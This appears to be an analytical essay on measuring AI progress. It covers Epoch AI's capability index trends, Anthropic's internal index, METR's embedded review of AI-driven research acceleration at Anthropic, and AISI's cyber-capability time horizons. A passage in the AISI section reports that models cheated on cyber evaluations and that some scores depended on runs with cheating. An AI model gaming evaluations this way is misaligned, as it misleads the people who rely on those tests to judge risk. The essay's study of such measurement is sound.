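Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to compare how well the eight curves forecast later results. It fitted each curve to the early models only, measured how far the curve missed the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first forecast used data up to June 2024. Choosing the curve that best fit the full record would have favoured the flexible ones. A quadratic, for example, can never fit past data worse than a straight line, because a line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero. Epoch AI measured the errors over several periods but decided beforehand that six months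 would be the main one, so it could not choose whichever period gave the neatest answer.

It also prepared the data in four ways: keeping only record-setting models, keeping the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, taking the best score available on each day, and drawing a straight line between one record and the next. The straight-line version matters because a developer that splits one large improvement into five small releases adds five points to the chart, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

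Epoch AI then dropped individual models, or blocks covering a tenth of the data, to see whether another curve would outperform the top-ranked one. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. On each measure that accelerated, several curves with a rising rate did well, so the study supports acceleration over a single straight-line trend much more firmly than it supports any particular curve shape.

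The reasoning split was the best overall choice of curve for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Cross-validation doesn't remove its advantage of hindsight, because Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived and had done well. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include it. The curve describes what happened in 2024 well, but it can't be used to predict the next such break.

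The split also does not show that written reasoning caused the speed-up, because developers changed several things within a few months. They let models use more computation on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A real acceleration could also easily have gone undetected, because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, and the forecasts in the test began in January 2025, after the supposed break.

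Epoch AI warns against generalising from the other three. They consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind, and developers have targeted them. Progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

### Where to break the line

Even if the ECI did accelerate, the slope depends on where the analyst puts the break. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, requiring the trend lines before and after each date to meet. The best date was April 8, 2024, with the frontier rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which separate models by type, show gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

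The April date is earlier than OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, and so is the entire 90% interval for the break, which runs from March 2023 to August 19, 2024. This is probably because the lines are required to meet. On the day of the release, Epoch AI's newer fit puts the reasoning line at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The reasoning line is steeper, and if it is extended backward, it meets the other line in early February 2024. Requiring the lines to meet therefore places the break months before the release that caused it.

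The level jump in 2024 was 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two-line fit includes some of that jump in its slope, which may be why it gives 15.5 points a year rather than 14.

The evidence for some kind of break is decent for a dataset of only 17 record-setting models. A two-line fit was better than a single line on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and it was also better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The ratio of the two slopes is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with smooth exponential growth in this analysis, though it did in the April study.

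The frontier can also bend when the lead passes from one company to another. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. On this account, each company accelerated once, and Anthropic's acceleration may have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That would be an alternative to the popular explanation that AI coding agents are speeding up Anthropic's research.

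The September data partly support this. Anthropic's scores rose at 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 they rose at 23 points a year. But Fable is a new product line. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5, released in July, the rate was only 17.5. The doubling thus depends a good deal on which model marks the end of the line, and eight months is a short time from which to estimate a slope. (Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models.)

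### Fable 5.2 against the line

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on November 9, 2026. The table shows how far ahead of each trend line that score is. The line with the 11.2-point slope runs straight from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, without accounting for any break in 2024.

| Line | Points a year | Prediction for November 9 | Fable 5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 168.3 | 4.8 months |
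| Through o1-mini | 14 | 166.8 | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI's fit to reasoning models | 14.2 | 167.9 | 5.2 months |
| Through Claude Fable 5 | 15.5 | 169.0 | 3.9 months |
| Through Claude Fable 5 | 11.2 | 167.2 | 7.3 months |

The model is four to seven months ahead of all five lines. Epoch AI's fit is the best of the five because it uses all 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June rather than depending on one. At its old slope, the non-reasoning line would have reached only about 146 by November. A forecast based on the pre-2024 trend would be more than four years behind.

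Epoch AI's fit also includes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, which accounts for both uncertainty in the scores and the usual scatter around the line. For November 9, the interval is 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge, and about one record in twenty should land at or above that edge if the trend has not changed. This could mean the trend has sped up, but people check every new record against the line, and under an unchanged trend the chance that at least one of three records lands that high is about 14%.

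The line and the score also come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI fitted the line to scores from September 1, then switched to a Bayesian method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced this method to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4 and didn't notably change any frontier score. Yet GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's breakdown and 169 in their newsletter, perhaps because more benchmark results had come in.

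If the whole line rose by one point, Fable 5.2's lead would shrink to 4.3 months. If it rose by three points, as Astra did, the lead would shrink to 2.6 months, well inside the prediction interval. The real shift is probably closer to one point, but we would have to refit the line to be sure.

Claude Fable 5's score is also an unreliable reference point. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked some test prompts. Evaluators could count the blocked prompts as failures or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its own index. If something similar lowered Fable 5's ECI, the line through it is too low and part of Fable 5.2's apparent jump had already happened by June.

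Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point", but a second followed within days. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, roughly level with Fable 5.2. The fitted line was at 168 by mid-November, so GPT-6.2 Astra was also about five months ahead of the line. Neither model, however, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

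Because two companies reached the same level, a fluke in one model's results is less likely. The scale could still be wrong, since both scores depend on the same estimated difficulties for the hardest benchmarks. The two models also came out too close together to show the slope after the jump. The earlier GPT-6 Astra does not appear in the data from September 1. If it came out between then and early November, its score of 169 was one to three months ahead of the line, so the lead may have been growing through the autumn. But three data points in about two months are far too few to fit a trend.

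### Could both charts share the same error?

Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons appears to speed up in 2024. Epoch AI dates the bend in METR's data to October 2024, with a 40% faster rate afterwards. Some critics think a single artefact could have produced both bends, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

Their argument starts from how benchmarks are created. People write tests that separate the models of the day, and testers stop running the ones that no longer do. Reasoning models arrived alongside many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what these models do best. An index that includes these tests may favour the new models' strengths and so overstate how much general progress has sped up. The mix of tasks in METR's suite could also distort the trend. About a quarter are very short software actions,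 and most of the rest are longer projects. If small gains in ability raise success rates faster on the longer projects, a steadily improving model will seem to speed up as it moves from the short tasks to the longer ones.

The dates don't fit the METR half of the argument well. In the data that Epoch AI used, GPT-3.5 averaged 21% on METR's tasks and GPT-4 averaged 36%, so the frontier had crossed a seam at 25% by March 2023. By the estimated bend in October 2024, the best models were averaging about 50%. A different weighting of tasks could change these percentages, but the change would have to be large for the seam to line up with the bend.

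For the ECI, the critics point out that benchmarks released since 2024 have curves about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. Steepness alone shouldn't distort the index, because the formula estimates each benchmark's steepness, *a*, and divides it back out. But it might still have some effect, because the fitting procedure pulls the values of *a* towards one another. One critic found that without this pull the factor rises from 1.5 to about two. If the true factor is two and the index corrects for only 1.5, progress measured on the newer benchmarks looks a third faster than it is. Correcting for this would lower the recent rate from 14.2 to about 10.7 points a year, which is still about 1.7 times the earlier rate of 6.4. This rough calculation suggests that steeper benchmarks explain only part of the acceleration.

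The objection that the tests favour reasoning is harder to dismiss. WeirdML, the only measure in the April study that is a single unchanging test, showed no acceleration, as both the critics' view and Epoch AI's own explanation would predict. A better test would score each model using only benchmarks that existed before it. If the 2024 acceleration still appeared, the choice of later benchmarks could not have caused it. But newer models would nearly saturate many of the older benchmarks, which would make their scores imprecise.

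Until someone does this, the agreement between the two charts is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. It is good evidence that models began improving faster at programming and mathematics, which both charts emphasise, but weak evidence about anything else. The same caution applies to Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's recent models do especially well on software engineering and an index with more coding tests would rank them higher.

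To check whether November's lead was a lasting change, an analyst should first rescore the older models with the version of the index that scored Fable 5.2 at 174, then refit the line without the new models and compare later records with it. On the present figures, the old trend reaches 175 by May 9, 2027. By that date, the frontier would be at 181 after a level jump followed by the usual 14 points a year, or at about 185 at Anthropic's recent rate of 23 points a year. Scores at the top of the index are uncertain by about three points either way, so a record of 185 in May would be hard to reconcile with the old line but could still be consistent with a level jump.

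## Progress measured inside Anthropic, from Claude Mythos Preview to October 2026

METR and Epoch AI usually see a model when its developer releases it, or a few weeks earlier. By then the developer's staff may have used it for some time. Public charts therefore lag behind the best existing model. The size of the lag depends on how fast models are improving and how long developers wait to release them.

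### How a delay distorts the public line

Suppose the best model anywhere gains 14 points a year on the ECI, and each model reaches the public three months after the developer's staff start using it. The best public model is then always 3.5 points behind the best model anywhere. A forecaster who extends the public trend line will get the pace of progress right but date each milestone three months late.

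Changes in the release delay distort the slope of the public trend. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that time, and a true rate of 14 points a year appears to be 9.3. If the delay shrinks from six months to two, the same rate appears to be 18.7. A developer can therefore appear to progress faster just because it starts releasing models sooner. A constant delay also makes a real acceleration show up late. If the delay is three months and the pace doubles, the public trend keeps its old slope for three months while the gap between internal and public progress grows from 3.5 points to seven.

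Claude Mythos Preview has at least three possible dates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code its staff contribute and marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. METR tested an early version in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and Anthropic announced the model on April 7. Dating the model a month earlier adds a month to its lead over any trend line, unless the analyst also dates the older models a month earlier.

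### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's version of the ECI (the AECI) uses Epoch AI's approach with a different set of benchmarks, some of them internal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports Mythos Preview's test results, introduced the model as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. A day later, Anthropic changed the wording to clarify that the index in the card was its internal version, not the public leaderboard. Scores differ between the two indexes, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.2 on Epoch AI's and about 152.5 on Anthropic's.

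Anthropic's earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. To express this rise as a change of pace, Anthropic split the line at an earlier model and compared the slopes before and after it. It did this twice and got very different results.

| Line broken at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
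| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from where the break is placed. If a model is J points above the old line, and the break is t years before its release, the slope after the break is higher by about J/t. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line of 13.6 points a year, fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6. If the break is at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, those 5.8 points add about 16 points a year to the slope and bring it to 29, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. If the break is at Opus 4.6, two months before, they add about 35. A single jump will therefore produce a large ratio if the analyst puts the break just before it, even if the underlying pace hasn't changed.

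At 13.6 points a year, the 5.8-point lead equals 5.1 months of progress. Anthropic attributed the rise to its human researchers' work, not to help from AI, but gave no details.

### Eight months of progress in two?

Some readers of the system card concluded from the second ratio that the time horizon might double every month if that pace continued. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6, and two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals 8.6 months of progress at the old rate.

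The chart in the card supports a slope below 67.4 points a year. It shows Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a rise of about eight points in two months. That is six months' progress at the old rate, or about 48 points a year, whereas a slope of 67.4 would need a rise of 11 points. In the same argument, the jump was converted into a time horizon of 87 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for an early version of the model was 55 hours, although METR's tasks were too short to measure either figure well.

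Mythos Preview's gain may have come simply from its size. Leaked material described a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus line. A developer gets this kind of gain only when it moves up a size. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this explanation. It scored only 1.0 points above the old trend line, which put it less than a month ahead and within the margin of error. If Anthropic had found a much better way to train models of every size, Opus 4.7 would probably have scored higher.

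Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the two models appeared so close together that Mythos Preview had little time to help build Opus 4.7. Attributing the jump to Mythos Preview's size affects whether to expect another one soon, but it doesn't make the model any less capable.

Another reply is that Anthropic's benchmarks may overstate how good its models are, because a developer can optimise for tests it uses every day. Public benchmarks have this problem too. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model's general score depended most on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects, and would fall by 0.9 points without it. The paper also read from Anthropic's charts that the typical solution on SWE-bench Pro had an estimated 42% chance of having been memorised, compared with 35% on the older SWE-bench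 Verified, which many people distrust because of memorisation.

The third reply came from the writer Ramez Naam, who had Claude convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and got a much smaller jump. At least one point on Naam's chart, the score of Claude 3 Opus, does not match the public figure. But *How good is Mythos?* reached a similar answer in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the public trend |
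|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.4 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro and a few others | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Anthropic's scores, converted by regression | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

On Anthropic's chart the analysis had put the same model five to seven months ahead.

That drop occurs because Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the public trend also includes models from OpenAI and Google. Rescaling alone cannot explain the drop, because converting each score x to c + kx multiplies both the model's lead in points and the slope of the line by k, leaving the lead in months unchanged. The two results are compatible if Anthropic's own trend had been roughly four months behind the trend for the best models from any company, so that most of the April rise was Anthropic catching up.

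The public line is the right comparison for judging what the best available AI could do in April 2026, and Mythos Preview was a small surprise on it. Judging whether research at Anthropic had become more productive requires Anthropic's own line, because a company can speed up a great deal while still behind its competitors.

### Mythos 5 and the August risk report

Before the next model, Claude Mythos 5, was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound from the tasks. The model still sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several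 weeks.

METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, a view that a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported. Because there was no upper bound, the tests could not have ruled out something larger. They do count against one reading of April, that Mythos Preview was just early and the old line would soon catch up. That line needed five months to reach Mythos Preview's score, yet two months later Mythos 5 generally did better still. (METR compared it with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the true gap may be smaller.)

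By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had sped up its own research by less than a factor of two, according to the public version of its risk report (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

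### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had seen the private report because it was by then working inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training runs, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask for or receive access to the models. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, and had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything not already public.

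Because METR had the scores of unreleased models, it could plot each model at the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which is not possible in any public chart. This removes much of the distortion from changing release delays.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

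METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is the team's judgement, not a statistical calculation, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. The published measurement behind it comes from the AECI. The table lists each version of that measurement and the extra progress it would mean over a year.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Extra months of progress in a year |
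|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 (1.3–3) | 12 (4–24) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 11 (6–22) |
| AECI, under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 | 1–23 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 5 |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row shows the effect of changing METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing it stretches or compresses the top of the scale, where all the models since October 2025 are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR therefore can't rule out an acceleration of only 10% from the benchmarks alone, and its confidence in a larger one depends heavily on other evidence.

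METR leaves open two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it was improving, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide and 1.4 may be too low. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to readers of public frontier charts, because those charts track whichever company is ahead.

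### How much of it came from AI

METR subjectively estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would be 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

For now, AI mainly assists people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff reported "signs of life".

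Staff also said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a speedup that large could fit with progress only doubling. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the redacted parts.

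Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for slightly lower figures and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her estimate roughly agrees with the 12 in the polls, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since METR regarded the polls as very loose and a result of five or 20 would also have been consistent with her estimate.

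Anthropic's staff surveys had already caused a dispute in the spring. In an opt-in poll, 130 staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey, included in an Anthropic risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic itself thought that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the pace of progress. That estimate assumes that labour matters far less relative to experiments than it does in Cotra's model.

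The amount of code is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the effective research output per person, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In another internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is over four doublings in eleven months, but there are no earlier results to compare it with, so it does not show that the pace of improvement changed.

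The most direct challenge to the 80% is about computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the compute used for experiments matters as well. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

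labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If labour and compute both grow fourfold, progress also grows fourfold, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Some of the added labour comes from new hires, which further reduces AI's share. Tadepalli estimates that share at less than half.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, the compute is partly an effect of AI, and counting it as one moves the share back towards METR's figure. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that needs a matching increase in experiment compute can continue only as fast as Anthropic can obtain chips, while one that comes from AI labour alone could reinforce itself.

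### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying it did so to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the redactions also cover METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speed-up to AI.

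Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the 80% figure or examine the argument for it. They cannot run the unreleased models whose scores bend the line, or tell whether Anthropic's internal benchmarks favour its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that the analysis of those bottlenecks was itself redacted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

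Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Moving compute from safety work to capabilities could speed up model progress without any help from AI, and the published assessment does not show whether this happened.

METR disclosed two possible influences on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, then declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also said that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement shows that METR did not badly misread the company, but gives outsiders no new evidence.

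The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The range of estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9, is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. The baselines may also differ. METR notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case twice that rate would be less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

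### A jump in April or a steeper line

The table compares the April rise with METR's finding, using Anthropic's old trend line of 13.6 points a year as the baseline. It shows how many points above that line Anthropic's best model should be under each explanation.

| Date | Level jump in April | 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 5, 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 0 | 4.3 |
| April 7, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 5.8 | 6.3 |
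| October 1, 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

In April the two explanations' predictions differed by only half a point, so Anthropic could not have distinguished between them in the system card, however it calculated the slope. The evidence from February favours the jump, because Opus 4.6 was close to the old line. But Opus 4.6 was only the best released model, and Anthropic may already have had a better unreleased one.

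Whether progress jumped once or has stayed faster depends on which later models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, with released models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models that METR added don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The best reading is therefore that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has followed a steeper trend since late 2025. Mythos Preview's larger size probably made the change look more sudden than it was.

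Public scores give this some independent support. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was one to two months ahead of the trend in April, Claude Fable 5 was about half a month ahead in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead in November. If the frontier had advanced at 1.4 times its old pace since October 2025, it would have been about three months ahead in June and five in November. The November score matches this, but the June score is too low, perhaps because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some test prompts. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's trend line already includes models from the faster period. Still, if April had brought only a one-time jump, the lead would not have been larger in November.

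The evidence that benchmark lag makes public charts understate the rate of progress is weaker. Public charts trail Anthropic's internal models, but that would make their slope too shallow only if the delay were growing, and the published evidence doesn't show whether it is. Benchmark saturation could also make the slope too shallow, and METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

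When a company's own chart shows a surprise, an analyst should first date every model from when most of the company's staff could use it. The analyst should then fit a line to the models before the surprise, measure how far at least two later models are above it, and repeat the exercise with other developers' models included. On Anthropic's index, a one-time jump would leave the lead over the line at about six points in April 2027, while the pace METR estimated would bring it to about 18.

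## The UK AI Security Institute's forecasts of cyber capability

AISI's chart tracks only hacking, whereas Anthropic's index averages many skills. Mythos Preview departed from AISI's trend line more clearly than from METR's or Epoch AI's. When AISI began testing models in 2023, the models could handle tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had begun completing tasks that typically need an expert with ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These experience levels show that models are improving but not how fast, so AISI also estimates time horizons.

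### Hacking skill in expert hours

AISI calculates these horizons from a set of tasks it calls its narrow suite. Most are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some involve attacking a website, and others breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The full suite had 96 tasks by mid-2026. For comparisons with older models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them, only eight of which are at expert level.

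AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It used a success threshold of 80%, stricter than the 50% METR uses for its headline figure, and gave models a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

### From eight months to 4.7

The table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year under each of AISI's estimates.

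| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1–5.0 months | 5.3- to 7.6-fold |

Three months of progress is unlikely to explain the whole revision. If both trend lines start from the same horizon in December 2024, the first gives 1.4 doublings by November 2025 and the second gives 3.0 by February 2026, so the horizon would have had to double about 1.6 times in three months. Several strong models came out in that period, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. But the February estimate covers only the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, and AISI does not give a starting date for the November estimate. If the November estimate started earlier, part of the revision reflects a change in the period covered, as on METR's chart.

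The last row of the table shows that the February estimate does not depend on any single model. Even the longest doubling time with one model left out is far shorter than eight months. However, this test can't detect an error that affects every model, because the tasks stay the same. METR's data are a better check because they come from different tasks. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

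AISI then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, under the same token limit. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and when AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time as well.

The models failed so few long tasks that AISI could tell both were well above the trend line but not how far above. It also has only a few human timings for those six tasks. A fluke is less likely because two companies' models did so well in the same month, but both results depend on the same six tasks. Cheating may also have affected some scores. In July, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results on METR's suite had depended heavily on how a few runs with cheating were scored.

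### What a 2.5-million-token limit hides

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it success rates on the narrow suite were too high to calculate a horizon. But that is a small budget for an attacker. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so an attempt that used the full 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 at the same price per token.

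The limit matters most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it, using both its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. One-minute tasks take thousands of tokens and one-hour tasks take millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a strong model's time horizon depends on those tasks. Token use varies a lot around this pattern, which is why Mythos Preview could finish tasks of eight hours or more within the limit.

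AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, found in March that models succeed more often with larger token budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, then tested ten models on AISI's hacking tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at that limit. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given at least ten million tokens.

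Larger budgets don't help this much in every field. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. Hacking probably benefits more because a model can try an exploit, see whether it works and try again.

On hacking tasks, newer models gain the most from larger token budgets. They solve more of the hard tasks in at least two of five attempts, and they succeed more consistently on the tasks they can solve. For models released in the year to mid-2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, and the time horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold.

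There is good evidence that the limit makes the slope too shallow, but the 60% figure is less certain. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. That is longer than the suite's longest task in May, which was 12 hours. The 14-hour estimate also depends partly on the penalty used in fitting, as the highest horizons on METR's chart do.

The two-hour figure is also surprising because Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more under the same limit. One possible reason is that models fail some tasks that people finish quickly, which lowers the fitted curve.

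The token limit could also have exaggerated April's jump, though AISI's figures suggest that it was not the main cause. Newer models solve hacking tasks with fewer tokens, which helps them on a test with a token limit but not on one without. If that explained most of the jump, the frontier's lead should have shrunk when models were given more tokens. Its lead over one recent model, which AISI does not name, did not shrink. That model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with the small budget and four hours with the large one, and the frontier horizon was 3 times as long with the small budget and 3.5 times as long with the large one.

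### Lyptus Research's parallel study

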